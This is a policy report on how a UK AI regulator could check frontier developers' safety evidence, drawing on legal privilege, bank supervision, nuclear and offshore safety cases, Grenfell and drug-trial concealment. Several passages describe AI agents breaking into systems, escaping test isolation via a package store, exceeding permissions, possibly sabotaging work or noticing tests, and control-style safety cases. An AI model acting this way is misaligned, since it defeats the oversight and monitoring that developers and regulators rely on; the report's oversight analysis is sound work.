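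After an incident, engineers could write a factual account of what the model did, when staff noticed and what they changed, while the lawyers put their views on liability in a separate document. The developer would then have little reason to withhold the factual account, and the lawyers could still write frankly. Keeping the two separate takes little work if staff do it from the start, but removing legal advice from a mixed report a year later is slow and invites disputes over individual paragraphs.

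The regulator cannot challenge a claim of privilege over a document it does not know exists. A notice should therefore require the developer to list each withheld item's date, author and recipients, the form of privilege claimed and the run numbers of any tests the item discusses. The recipients' job titles matter in England because they help show whether the lawyer was communicating with the "client" in the narrow sense. The law also needs to set a penalty for a poor list. Williams found Meta's list insufficient, but Meta did not lose its privilege as a result.

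**Review by independent counsel.** Someone other than the developer has to check doubtful privilege claims, and the regulator's investigators should not see the documents during the check. American judges often read disputed documents privately, as Williams did. In September 2026, lawyers for people suing Meta asked for a special master, an outside expert appointed by the court, to check its privilege claims (Law360's *In re*). In the UK, the Serious Fraud Office already uses independent barristers to separate privileged documents from other material it seizes.

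An AI regulator could do the same, but only if Parliament expressly provided for it. Rose's judgment in *Sports Direct* did not allow "even a technical breach of privilege", and sending a privileged document to a reviewer without the developer's consent could be such a breach. The law should also set a deadline for reviewing a developer's claims. The District asked the court to rule on Meta's four documents in August 2025, and the last appeal ended eleven months later. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its August warning, so a review would need to finish within days.

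**Disclosure without general waiver.** A developer willing to show the regulator a privileged report may fear that it would then have to give the report to everyone who sues. ENRC's lawyers warned the company of this risk before it met the Serious Fraud Office. English law allows a company to share a document for a limited purpose and keep its privilege against others. In *Privileged material not compellable by regulator*, Rogers reports growing use of agreements to share documents on these terms in Irish regulatory investigations and warns that careless drafting can destroy the privilege.

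This would reassure an American developer less than a British one, because most US federal appeals courts have held that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a government body also loses the privilege against private litigants, and a UK statute cannot change that. American developers will therefore often refuse to share privileged reports even when they have nothing to hide from the regulator. This makes the separate factual account more useful than any waiver agreement.

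### Trade secrets and self-incrimination

Trade secrets are not privileged, so a developer can't refuse a notice merely because a document would reveal how it trains or tests its models. A confidentiality agreement with an outside evaluator, such as the one METR signed with OpenAI, doesn't override a statutory demand either. The developer can reasonably ask the regulator to protect what it receives. UK law already makes it a crime for Ofcom to disclose companies' information without their consent or a lawful reason. The most sensitive files, such as transcripts that show how to defeat a safeguard, could stay on the developer's premises, where the regulator's staff would read them.

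The privilege against self-incrimination is a separate right to refuse to give answers that could lead to one's own prosecution. In England it protects companies as well as people. English courts have been reluctant to extend it to documents that existed before the demand, so it would rarely affect test logs or risk assessments. It matters more when a developer receives a notice requiring a written explanation of an incident, since an AI agent's break-in to a computer system might lead to a criminal investigation. Parliament usually compels the answer but restricts its use, and an AI law could do the same. Under section 174 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, for example, prosecutors generally cannot use a person's compelled statements to investigators against them in a criminal trial, except for offences such as lying to the regulator.

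## How do UK financial regulators check the evidence firms supply?

UK banks measure much of their own risk and benefit financially when the figure is low. Their main supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England responsible for the soundness of banks and insurers. The PRA approves many of the banks' methods in advance, expects people who did not build a model to check it, and can send in outside experts at a bank's expense. From 2027 it will also limit how much a bank's own figure can count. Several of these checks already existed when Citigroup and Standard Chartered sent the PRA wrong figures, which Citigroup did for more than four years.

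### Why a bank wants a low figure

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set the minimum as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, meaning the bank's loans and other assets, each scaled by how risky it is. A £100 million set of loans counts as £20 million at a risk weight of 20% and £50 million at 50%. In December 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee put the right level of capital for the banking system at about 13% of risk-weighted assets, down from 14%, according to the *Prudential Regulation Authority Annual Report 2025/26* (2026).

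Under the standard method, the regulator sets the risk weights, which help determine how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. Banks with permission can instead use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would lose if they did. Lower estimates let the bank lend more with the same capital. A frontier AI developer has a similar reason to prefer that its model's hacking score fall below the threshold.

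### Approving the method before the bank uses it

Banks need the PRA's permission before they use their own models to set risk weights, so they can't try several methods on their loans each quarter and report whichever gives the lowest figure. Since January 2026 the PRA has aimed to decide complete applications within 18 months for first-time permission and within six months for a material change to an existing model.

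An AI developer can do something similar, because UK law doesn't stop it from choosing a scoring rule after seeing the results. That choice can change a score greatly, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could approve the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the minimum computing budget before the tests begin.

The PRA's timetable would be far too slow for approving each AI model, since developers can release one within weeks of a worrying test result. Approving a method once and letting the developer use it for several models would be more realistic. The regulator would still have to review the method often, because a test can become inadequate for new models within months.

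Approval also doesn't keep a model accurate. Insurers use internal models to calculate their capital requirements too, and the PRA reports that its analysis of 2025 data continues to show "systemic model drift" in general insurance. Insurers were too optimistic about the profit they would make on their policies, so their capital requirements may be too low. The drift persists even though insurers have long records of claims and the PRA can compare their models with one another. The PRA now plans a more evidence-based treatment of expected profit.

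In some areas the PRA has decided not to rely on firms' estimates at all. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) explains that from January 2027, banks that use their own estimates for loans repaid from a property's rent or other income must switch to the standard method or apply to use a simpler approach called slotting.

### Validators with no stake in the answer

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to check their own models both before and after it reviews them. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), took effect in May 2024 and covers banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. Under the statement, the people who validate a model should take no part in developing it and have no stake in whether the bank approves it. A bank can achieve this by giving validators separate managers and pay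 incentives, or by asking an independent party to review the validators' test results.

Validators check whether the model makes sense, whether staff have implemented it correctly, and whether it keeps performing as intended. The bank must also keep an inventory of its models, including those in development and those it has retired. An index of AI evaluations would serve a similar purpose.

A frontier developer could adopt this separation without new science. The team that runs the 40 hacking exercises would report to one executive. A second team, whose bonuses did not depend on the release date, would re-score a sample of the transcripts and try to get a higher score from the model. Without its own computing budget, the second team could only comment on the first team's work.

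Independent validation inside a firm is still the firm's own evidence. Banks assess themselves against the principles in SS1/23 at least once a year. They don't routinely send the results to the PRA, but it can ask for them. By its 2026 annual report, the PRA had finished reviewing how the first group of banks was applying the principles and planned to finish the rest by the end of the year. Checking whether banks follow the principles has therefore taken more than two years, in a sector the PRA already knew well.

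The principles are also poorly suited to generative AI. In June, members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a forum run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), discussed this problem, pointing to unpredictable outputs, suppliers that reveal little about their systems, and underlying models that can change independently of the product built on them. A bank that builds a service on a frontier model has to validate that model, even though its test records belong to another company. If an AI regulator could obtain those records, it might be able to tell banks whether their supplier's claims are accurate.

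### Outside experts at the firm's expense

When the PRA or the FCA doubts what a firm has told it, or lacks the expertise to judge, it can require a skilled person review, which is a report on the firm by an independent expert, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA sets the scope of every review it requires, and the firm always pays. The firm usually appoints the expert, but the regulator can do so instead.

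| Regulator and year | Reviews | Expert appointed by the regulator | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA, 2024/25 | 28 | 5 | £22.2m |
| PRA, 2025/26 | 14 | 0 | £7.0m |
| FCA, 2025/26 | 31 | 5 | £47.6m for the 19 reviews completed that year |

The latest reviews cost an average of about £0.5 million each for the PRA and £2.5 million for the FCA, though the PRA's figure covers reviews it commissioned during the year, some at estimated cost, and the FCA's covers reviews that finished. Half of the PRA's 14 reviews concerned firms' controls and risk management. The FCA's largest category was financial crime, with 12 reviews. The number of reviews varies a good deal from year to year. The PRA attributes part of the fall in its costs to cheaper reviews of regulatory reporting, so it evidently uses outside experts to check the returns that banks send in.

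The weakness of this arrangement is that an expert whom the firm chose and paid may hope to work for it again. The regulator reduces this risk by setting the scope of the review, so the firm can't steer the expert away from awkward questions, and can reduce it further by appointing the expert directly. The PRA did so in one of four reviews between March and May 2026, according to its *Skilled Persons Reviews commissioned in Q1 2026/27*.

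The skilled person review is probably the financial regulators' most useful tool for an AI regulator to copy. The regulator would write the questions, whereas METR and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to work on terms agreed with OpenAI. The cost would also be manageable, since estimates for an AI audit are within the range that financial firms already pay.

An AI regulator would find it harder to recruit experts than the financial regulators do. Eleven firms carried out the FCA's 31 reviews, and the regulators can draw on many accountants and consultants. Only a few organisations can competently read an AI agent's transcripts, and several of them depend on developers for income or access to models. An AI regulator would probably need to appoint the expert itself more often than the FCA does, and to ask about the expert's recent contracts, as the European Commission must before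 it appoints outside evaluators.

### Managers who answer personally

Senior managers at banks need the regulators' approval to take up their posts, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. The PRA expects one of those statements to cover model risk. If the models go wrong, the regulator knows who was responsible, and that manager can't deny it. An executive who signed a statement about AI records would be in a similar position if the law attached a personal penalty to it.

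The PRA rarely fines individuals. In the year to February 2026 it fined one, George Jay Hambro, a former non-executive director of Wyelands Bank, who paid £72,000. It found that he had shown a serious lack of skill, care and diligence over how the bank recognised its capital, assessed large exposures and managed conflicts of interest with the wider GFG Alliance group. The PRA had fined the bank's former chief executive, Iain Hunter, £118,808 in January 2024.

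Hambro was fined in April 2025, more than five years after the conduct ended. Wyelands had begun winding down in March 2020, so the penalties came too late to change how it was run. Their value is as a warning to other managers. The sums are modest for senior bankers, though a public finding can damage a career. At the end of February 2026 the PRA was investigating five more individuals.

Personal liability would be harder to apply to frontier developers, because the people who decide on releases mostly work in the United States. A UK law could require each developer to name a senior manager in Britain, but that person might know little about tests run in San Francisco. The law would have to give the manager a right to see the evaluation index and question the staff who compiled it. Otherwise, the developer could comply by appointing someone to take the blame.

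### One scenario for every bank

Every two years the Bank of England tests whether the major banks could survive a severe economic shock. It gives them all the same scenario, each bank estimates its losses, and Bank of England staff compare those estimates with their own. The 2025 scenario combined persistent inflation, rising global interest rates, deep recessions in the UK and abroad, much higher unemployment and sharp falls in asset prices. The Bank concluded that the banking system could keep supporting households and businesses through it. The PRA ran a similar exercise for life insurers in 2025 and published each firm's result for the first time.

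When every bank uses the same scenario, the regulator can compare their answers. If four banks expect to lose 3% of their mortgage lending and a fifth with similar customers expects to lose 1%, the regulator knows which bank to question, even before it has worked out the right figure. An AI regulator could likewise require each developer to run the same exercises with the same tools and budget, then ask AISI to repeat a sample.

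A developer that saw the exercises in advance could train its model on them, whereas a bank that learns the scenario in advance can't easily change the loans it has already made. The regulator would therefore have to keep the exercises secret until the day of the test and check afterwards that they had not leaked into the training data. It would also need to replace them each time, which would make scores harder to compare from year to year.

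### Wrong returns

The worst known failures came from banks' regular returns on their capital and liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets that let them meet withdrawals), not from sophisticated models.

In November 2019 the PRA (2019) fined three Citigroup businesses in the UK a combined £43.9 million. It found that for all or part of the period between June 2014 and December 2018, their system for producing regulatory returns was not designed, implemented or operating effectively, and the returns were incomplete and inaccurate. FinTech Futures' *Citigroup fined record £43.9m for ‘widespread’ regulatory reporting failures* reports that six errors had a material or potentially material effect. Citigroup had assigned too few people to its liquidity returns and had not interpreted the technical rules carefully enough. The PRA did not have an accurate picture of the capital or liquidity of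 Citigroup Global Markets, one of the three businesses.

The PRA learned of the most striking error in October 2016, when Citigroup Global Markets reported that it had misstated its liquidity coverage ratio by up to 47% for about nine months (Euromoney's *UK PRA hits Citigroup with record fine over mis-reporting*). The ratio compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it might lose in a crisis. The three businesses also had to resubmit many returns between 2015 and 2017, some several times. The PRA therefore had plenty of signs that something was wrong, yet the failings it penalised continued until the end of 2018. Euromoney interpreted the PRA's notice as showing that Citigroup made basic errors and was not trying to deceive anyone.

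In October 2017 the PRA was worried that Standard Chartered could suddenly lose dollar funding, so it imposed a temporary extra liquidity measure on the bank. The bank misreported the measure five times between March 2018 and May 2019, according to FX News Group's *PRA imposes £46.55 million fine on Standard Chartered Bank*. The PRA (2021) found that the bank lacked adequate checks on the figure and did not have enough suitable staff to investigate possible mistakes. It fined the bank £46.55 million, reduced from £66.5 million because the bank agreed to settle.

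The PRA also penalised Standard Chartered for breaching its duty to be open and cooperative with the regulator, which suggests that the bank did not tell it about the problems promptly or fully enough. Notes to the PRA's announcement refer to a letter about the reliability of regulatory reporting that PRA senior officials David Bailey and Rebecca Jackson had sent to chief executives. Metro Bank, a smaller lender, was fined £5.376 million for reporting failures the same month, so the problem was not confined to large international groups.

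Citigroup and Standard Chartered both held more capital or liquidity throughout than the core rules required, so the errors did not hide an imminent collapse. But the PRA could be sure of that only after it had the right figures. The cases also suggest that a regulator should expect honest mistakes in the first years of AI disclosure and budget for finding them. Standard Chartered, an established bank with a compliance department, got a new measure wrong five times in 15 months, and frontier developers would be filling in new forms about tests that change every few months.

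### The output floor

Approval, validation and outside review all try to make a bank's figure more accurate, while the output floor limits how much the bank can gain from a low one. The floor is part of Basel 3.1, the UK version of standards agreed by the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors. In December 2017 the Committee complained of a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk weights. The PRA expects the floor to put banks that use their own models on a more even footing with those that use the standard method.

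The bank adds up its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models where it has permission and once with the standard method throughout. It must then count whichever is higher, its own total or 72.5% of the standard total. Suppose the bank's models give £60 billion and the standard method gives £100 billion:

72.5% × £100bn = £72.5bn, which is more than £60bn, so the bank counts £72.5bn.

The table shows what happens as the bank's own figure falls. It uses the 13% benchmark for illustration, though each bank has its own requirement.

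| Bank's own total | Standard total | Total that counts | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £80bn | £100bn | £80bn | £10.4bn | £10.4bn |
| £72.5bn | £100bn | £72.5bn | £9.4bn | £9.4bn |
| £60bn | £100bn | £72.5bn | £7.8bn | £9.4bn |
| £40bn | £100bn | £72.5bn | £5.2bn | £9.4bn |

Once the bank's own total has fallen to £72.5 billion, lowering it further saves no more capital, whether the lower figure reflects better measurement or wishful thinking. The regulator only has to trust the standard method enough to use it as a backstop, and does not have to prove that a figure of £40 billion is wrong.

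The floor takes effect on 1 January 2027 at a lower percentage, which rises in steps to the full 72.5% in 2030, according to *What is Basel 3.1?*, a guide by Regnology, which sells reporting software. At 60%, the floor for the bank in the example would be £60 billion, so it would not affect the bank until the percentage rose above 60%. In January 2025 the UK delayed the start by a year, partly because it was unclear when other major jurisdictions would adopt the standards. The full floor will apply more than twelve years after the Committee's complaint.

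Regulators also set minimum values for some of the numbers banks feed into their models. For the unsecured part of a partly secured retail loan, a bank using its own estimates must assume it would lose at least 30% if the borrower defaulted, even if its records show smaller losses.

A bank already at the output floor has less reason to improve its models. It may also prefer riskier borrowers who pay more interest, if the standard method gives them the same weight as safer ones. The floor exempts UK subsidiaries of foreign groups unless they are ring-fenced banks, which keep everyday banking separate from a group's investment banking. This is presumably because the home country's regulator is supposed to apply a floor to the whole group. An AI rule with the same exemption would miss most frontier developers, which are American, and no US regulator would apply an equivalent rule to them.

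### What AI lacks

A bank's risk-weighted assets can be calculated by a standard method, which is a useful backstop when it is cautious and gives a higher figure than the bank's own. There is no agreed way to calculate how dangerous an AI model is. AISI's tests are the closest candidate, but they would make a poor floor because an outside test can easily give a lower figure than the developer's own.

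A cruder floor might still work. Suppose a regulator set four levels of required safeguards and gave each new model a default level based on the computing power used to train it and the abilities of its predecessor. If the default was level 4 and the developer's own tests pointed to level 2, the regulator could let the developer drop only to level 3. This would sometimes impose costly safeguards on a harmless model. It would also weaken the developer's incentive to run good tests, since the results could lower the level by only one step.

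Floors on assumptions would be easier to adopt, because they don't need a standard method. If a developer's safety case depends on its model refusing 99.9% of requests for help with a cyber attack, the regulator could require the developer to show that the risk would still be acceptable if the model refused only 95%. The developer would then have to rely on other safeguards as well, and a small error in the refusal tests would matter less.

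A bank can compare its model's predictions with a long history of losses. If it expects 1% of 10,000 similar loans to default in a year, it should see about 100 defaults, and in a normal year chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 20. If 150 borrowers default, the model is probably too optimistic, although a recession can also cause many defaults at once.

Developers could do the same for common misbehaviour. A company that expects its agents to exceed their permissions once in 10,000 tasks should see about 100 cases in a million tasks, and it can check its logs for them. This check works poorly for catastrophes because they are rare. If a developer put the chance of a disaster at one in 1,000 a year and the true figure were one in 50, the chance of seeing no disaster in ten years would still be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A decade without one would be very weak evidence that the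 developer's estimate was right, so the regulator would have to judge the reasoning and tests behind it.

The PRA can also draw on a large auditing profession. It must plan to meet the external auditors of the most important firms at least once a year, and it did so for all 38 firms in scope in 2025/26. Auditors see a bank's books for their own purposes and can warn the PRA about problems that don't show up in the bank's returns. Nobody independent regularly sees a frontier developer's test logs in this way.

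The firms regulated by the Prudential Regulation Authority paid its £350 million running costs for 2025/26 through fees. A similar levy on frontier developers could fund a regulator and help to train AI auditors. For the first few years, many qualified auditors would probably be former employees of the companies they were auditing.

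## How do UK safety regulators check the evidence operators supply?

Companies that run nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms must argue in writing that their operations are safe, and a regulator can stop them working if the argument is inadequate. Drug companies run the trials used to decide whether patients will get their products. Regulators in these industries can't check everything, so they trace selected claims back to the evidence, inspect the plant, or compare trial results with patients' medical notes. Even so, some companies have hidden or left out important facts for years. A regulator examining a frontier developer's safety case would face the same problem with far less experience.

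### How inspectors examine a nuclear safety case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. Each licence holder writes its own safety case, which ONR's *Safety cases* describes as all the documents that justify safety at every stage, from design to decommissioning. According to ONR's *LC 14* (2026), a guide to condition 14 of the standard licence, the company must give ONR copies of any safety documents ONR specifies. The condition works like a permanent information notice, but it also requires the company to have arrangements for writing the documents.

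A nuclear company checks its safety case before the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does. For activities that could do the most harm, people independent of both the case's writers and the operating staff may have to assess it before a nuclear safety committee considers it. The company chooses these activities by their potential hazard, including the harm that bad design or workmanship could cause. It can't avoid the stricter check by estimating that an accident is unlikely, whereas online services can reduce their duties by rating their risk as low.

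ONR's inspectors rarely read a whole safety case. Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, tells them to work out what they expect to find before they read much of it. They then compare the company's work with their own list, which helps to reveal omissions. Dallas considers omissions often the most serious faults, and an inspector who just read the document from start to finish could easily miss them. An AI inspector could likewise list the dangers and tests to expect for a model of a certain ability before opening the developer's file.

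Next, inspectors choose a few claims that are important, novel or uncertain and follow each one through the references to the original evidence. Dallas calls this "deep thin slice" sampling. In the imaginary model's safety case, an inspector might check the claim that experienced attackers need days to get round the refusals by reading the red-team report, then the transcripts, then the records of who the attackers were, how many hours they worked and which version of the model they attacked.

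Dallas considers three or four samples enough for most inspections. ONR is mostly looking for weaknesses in how a company works, which tend to affect many parts of a safety case. If a bad habit has affected half of the claims, four random samples have about a 94% chance of including at least one of them. When inspectors find a weakness, they take more samples to see how far it has spread. Small samples are less reliable for finding missing test runs. Four random log entries would have only about a 19% chance of revealing a 5% gap, compared with about 95% for 59 entries. An AI regulator would need both kinds of sampling, because a developer with generally careful staff could still leave out one important result.

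Inspectors should normally choose the samples themselves rather than let the company choose them. If time is short, they should check fewer items in the same depth. They should also be wary of spoken assurances on matters central to the case. If they accept one, they record the name of the person who gave it.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can commission work from specialist contractors, though only its inspectors make the regulatory decisions. In its assessments of new reactor designs, contractors have run their own accident calculations to compare with the designer's. If a company's safety case is inadequate, ONR can withhold permission for an activity or, in the most serious situations, order the company to shut the plant down.

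Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) rate a safety case as the company formally submitted it and ignore improvements that ONR prompted later. The rating therefore shows whether the company's own checks work. Under this rule, Ofcom would have rated Snap on its first risk assessment, not its third.

### Sellafield's missed checks

Dallas warns that a plant may not match its paperwork, so inspectors should visit it and test specific claims. The case of Sellafield Ltd, the state-owned company that runs Britain's largest nuclear site, shows why. ONR had approved the company's cyber security plan but later found that the company had not followed it between 2019 and 2023. Among other failures, the company had not arranged for authorised testers to check its computer systems each year, as the plan required.

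Sellafield Ltd pleaded guilty, and in October 2024 a court fined it £332,500. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The fine was small for a company that spends more than £2 billion a year, most of it public money.

A missed annual check is one of the easiest failures to detect, because the regulator knows when the testers' report is due and can ask for it. AI developers will make similar promises in their safety cases, such as repeating a test every month or reviewing every alert from a monitoring system. A regulator should ask for dated proof that staff did this work, not just a description of the procedure.

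### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave QC, who led the independent review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards it had identified "open" and about 30% "unclassified", yet gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. Haddon-Cave also criticised QinetiQ for failing to challenge the work properly.

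ONR's guidance on safety cases reprints Haddon-Cave's list of their common faults. Some companies have their safety cases written by consultants who have never seen the equipment. Some audits check whether a company followed the process but not whether the argument is right. The crews who operated the Nimrod at RAF Kinloss did not know that its original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

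Haddon-Cave also recommended an article by Tim Kelly of the University of York that lists traps in writing safety cases. One is the "apologetic safety case", in which the writers explain away a problem because redesigning the system would cost too much. Frontier developers are particularly exposed to this because, by the time they test a finished model, they have already paid to train it and competitors may be about to release their own. Kelly also warns that organisations often have people who can write a safety case but nobody with the skills to challenge one.

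The Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe, and a long but misleading flying record supported that assumption. A frontier model has often existed for only a few months, so its developer has even less excuse for assuming it is safe. A regulator could require the developer to have a separate team write the strongest argument that the model is dangerous, and to submit it with the safety case.

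ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, says a safety case should recognise its weaknesses and uncertainties. It would also require companies to tell readers when AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. This requirement is stricter than Ofcom's approach to Meta's AI-written risk assessments, and seems better suited to frontier developers, who might use their own models to draft the argument that those models are safe.

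### Independent verifiers offshore

Offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define a current safety case as one accepted by the regulator, which is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the energy secretary acting together. Operators must then keep to the case, and the regulator can prohibit operations. If a frontier developer were bound in the same way and promised in its safety case that staff would monitor every internal agent, it would break the law by leaving any of them unmonitored.

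The operator must also have an independent verifier examine the installation's safety-critical parts. These parts, which include computer programs, are those whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident and those meant to prevent or limit one. According to HSE's *Verification*, the verifier's assurance has to cover the whole life of the installation. The verifier can't examine anything it has been responsible for, and the operator must record any reservation the verifier expresses about the checking scheme.

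Offshore operators choose their own verifiers. *Offshore critical barrier identification; management of their continuing suitability and their verification* (Potter and Holroyd, 2017) explains that before Piper Alpha the government appointed six bodies to certify installations, and operators picked one and paid for it. Under the present system, the operator must make sure its verifier is competent. The operator also holds the legal duties. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* notes that the verifier has none under those earlier regulations. By 2017 there were four main verifiers, all former certifying bodies. A market for AI verifiers would probably be just as small.

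Potter and Holroyd, who worked for HSE, also describe a trial of a new way to inspect verification. A team of specialists read an operator's safety case and its verifier's reports and picked two or three possible disasters that the operator seemed to be managing badly. Inspectors then questioned the operator and the verifier about them. The trial showed that verifiers did not always have an up-to-date understanding of how the parts they checked related to the major hazards in the safety case, so a verifier could confirm that a valve works without knowing whether the installation needs a different one.

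The paper illustrates the danger with the Interocean 2, a drilling rig that sank during a move at about the time of Piper Alpha. Its stability assessment had assumed the kind of damage a ship collision causes, but the rig lost its towline and shifting cargo tore off deck vents, which let water into a large central space. The paper doesn't report how many operators took part in the trial or how often inspectors found gaps, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It is still fairly good evidence that the problem exists, because HSE was criticising a system it was responsible for.

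An AI law could use the concept of safety-critical parts, because a developer's safety case also relies on a limited number of safeguards. The table shows what a verifier could check.

| Safeguard | What a verifier could do | Is there a settled test? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of test environments | Inspect the settings and try to reach the outside world | Largely, from ordinary computer security |
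| Protection of the model's weights | Try to steal them, and check who has access | Largely, from ordinary computer security |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | Try to get past them | Partly, but nobody has agreed how much effort is enough |
| Monitoring of agents | Plant known misbehaviour and count how much the system catches | Partly, but real misbehaviour may look different |
| The model's own restraint | Put the model in tempting situations | No, because the model may notice the test |

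The July attack on Hugging Face began with a failure of isolation, the safeguard in the first row of the table. A verifier testing the isolation claim might have found the failure, but only if it had considered that agents could communicate through an internal package store. Conventional security checks on the first two safeguards could begin without any advance in AI research.

### Fire tests before Grenfell

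A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. The case is especially relevant to AI because these companies had real laboratory test results.

Celotex, which made most of the insulation, tested a wall containing its product in 2014 at the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory. The wall failed. Celotex then added fire-resistant boards near the sensors that determined the result, and the wall passed a second test. The test report did not mention the boards. The inquiry concluded that laboratory staff had been complicit.

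Arconic, which made the panels, knew from tests in 2004 that they burned much more dangerously when folded into the box-like shape later used at Grenfell than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed the extent of this danger until after the fire, but the company denies this. In 2005, a wall containing insulation made by Kingspan, a small amount of which was also on the tower, passed a fire test. Kingspan then marketed the insulation as suitable for tall buildings in general, although the result applied only to the exact wall tested.

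Frontier developers could make similarly misleading claims without inventing any scores. A company might publish the result for a model with all its safeguards on and say little about the version it licenses to other businesses. It might also run a second test with a helpful software change and describe only the second test. An outside laboratory's name on the report would not rule this out, particularly if the developer paid for the test and approved the wording.

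The inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of any product the regulator certifies. It also recommended a legal duty for manufacturers to supply, on request, every test result behind a claim about fire performance. An index of AI evaluations would serve the same purpose. A complete list of fire tests would have included Celotex's failed first test and Arconic's bad result. It would not have shown the boards in Celotex's second test unless someone had recorded how the wall was built, so the index should include each test's configuration.

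### Clinical trials and patient records

Before a clinical trial starts, a drug company decides what it will measure and how it will analyse the results, and submits this plan for approval. Inspectors from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) visit some of the companies, contractors and hospitals involved. They can compare the company's database with patients' medical notes and check the database's record of who changed an entry, when and why. If a patient's notes describe a bad reaction that is missing from the database, the inspectors can ask why.

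These checks suit AI evaluations well because they also start with a plan and produce raw records. MHRA also has the hospital's notes, which doctors write mainly to treat the patient and the drug company does not control. A frontier developer usually controls both the transcripts and the scores. Customers' logs could provide a similar independent record of how they use a model, but an internal evaluation has no equivalent unless an outside evaluator ran it.

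Inspecting trials helps only if the regulator sees the results. Seroxat, an antidepressant made by GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), was licensed in the UK only for adults, though doctors also prescribed it to children. In May 2003 GSK gave the regulator data from under-18 trials that had finished several years earlier. The data showed that the drug did not work for depression in that age group and increased the risk of suicidal behaviour. The next month, the regulator told doctors not to prescribe it to children with depression.

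The MHRA investigated for more than four years and examined about a million pages. In March 2008 it announced that there would be no prosecution, because the law had not clearly required GSK to report the results of trials outside the drug's licensed use. GSK denied improperly withholding anything. The government then tightened the law. Companies must now report both good and bad results from trials in any group of patients, whether or not the licence covers them.

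The old law's weakness resembles the EU AI Act's gap on unreleased models. A UK disclosure duty should cover anything relevant to how dangerous a model is, even if the developer hasn't released the model or doesn't advertise the use in question.

One of the Seroxat trials also shows why a regulator needs the underlying records. In 2001 the researchers reported that the drug was effective and generally well tolerated in adolescents. A separate team reanalysed the trial for the *BMJ* in 2015, using the company's internal reports and some of the individual patient records, and found that the drug was no better than a placebo and caused harm. The original report had labelled some suicidal behaviour "emotional lability", so anyone reading only the summary tables would have missed it. An AI developer could similarly label an agent's break-in to another computer as a "tool error" or "unexpected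 network use".

### How mature are AI safety cases?

AISI and other researchers have published several outlines of what an AI safety case could look like. One of the first, from 2024, is a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm through hacking. The developer lists the ways the model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks that represent each one, and shows that the model fails them even after strong efforts to elicit its capabilities. The template uses the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence that ONR expects.

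The easiest safety argument to check is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but this argument fails once the model passes tests for that capability. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that this has already happened for hacking. A safety case for such a model has to argue that safeguards will contain it or that it will not try to cause harm, and both claims are harder to support.

For the first claim, AISI and Redwood Research published a sketch of a safety case in 2025 that assumes a model might try to subvert its developer. A red team uses the model to attack the developer's safeguards as well as it can, and the developer argues that the model itself would do no better. The argument fails if the red team misses a strategy that the model later finds. For the second claim, AISI has sketched a case based on training models through debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a judge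 decides. That case depends on solving open research problems, and AISI presents it as a research plan.

Developers have published a few safety arguments about real models. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its work, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. An internal team and METR reviewed the report. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. This is roughly what an independent assessor should do, but Anthropic decided what to assess and what to give the reviewers, and no regulator could have rejected the report.

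The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case to consist mostly of intentions and principles early in a nuclear plant's design, and to contain fully developed evidence by the time the plant operates. By that standard, most AI safety cases are still at the design stage, even though the models are already in use.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This closely resembles nuclear regulation, where ONR can set points at which a company must stop until it has permission to go on. A company has to justify a reactor's design before construction begins, because some mistakes are very expensive to correct later. Training has similar stages, and some of its dangers arise before release, as in the Hugging Face attack by mostly unreleased models.

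A developer could write the first version of its safety case before training starts, stating what abilities it expects the model to gain and how it will contain them. At agreed points during training, it would test a saved copy and compare the results with those expectations. If the model were much better at hacking than the developer had predicted, the next stage of training would wait for a revised case. The comparisons would also give the regulator evidence of how well the developer understands its models.

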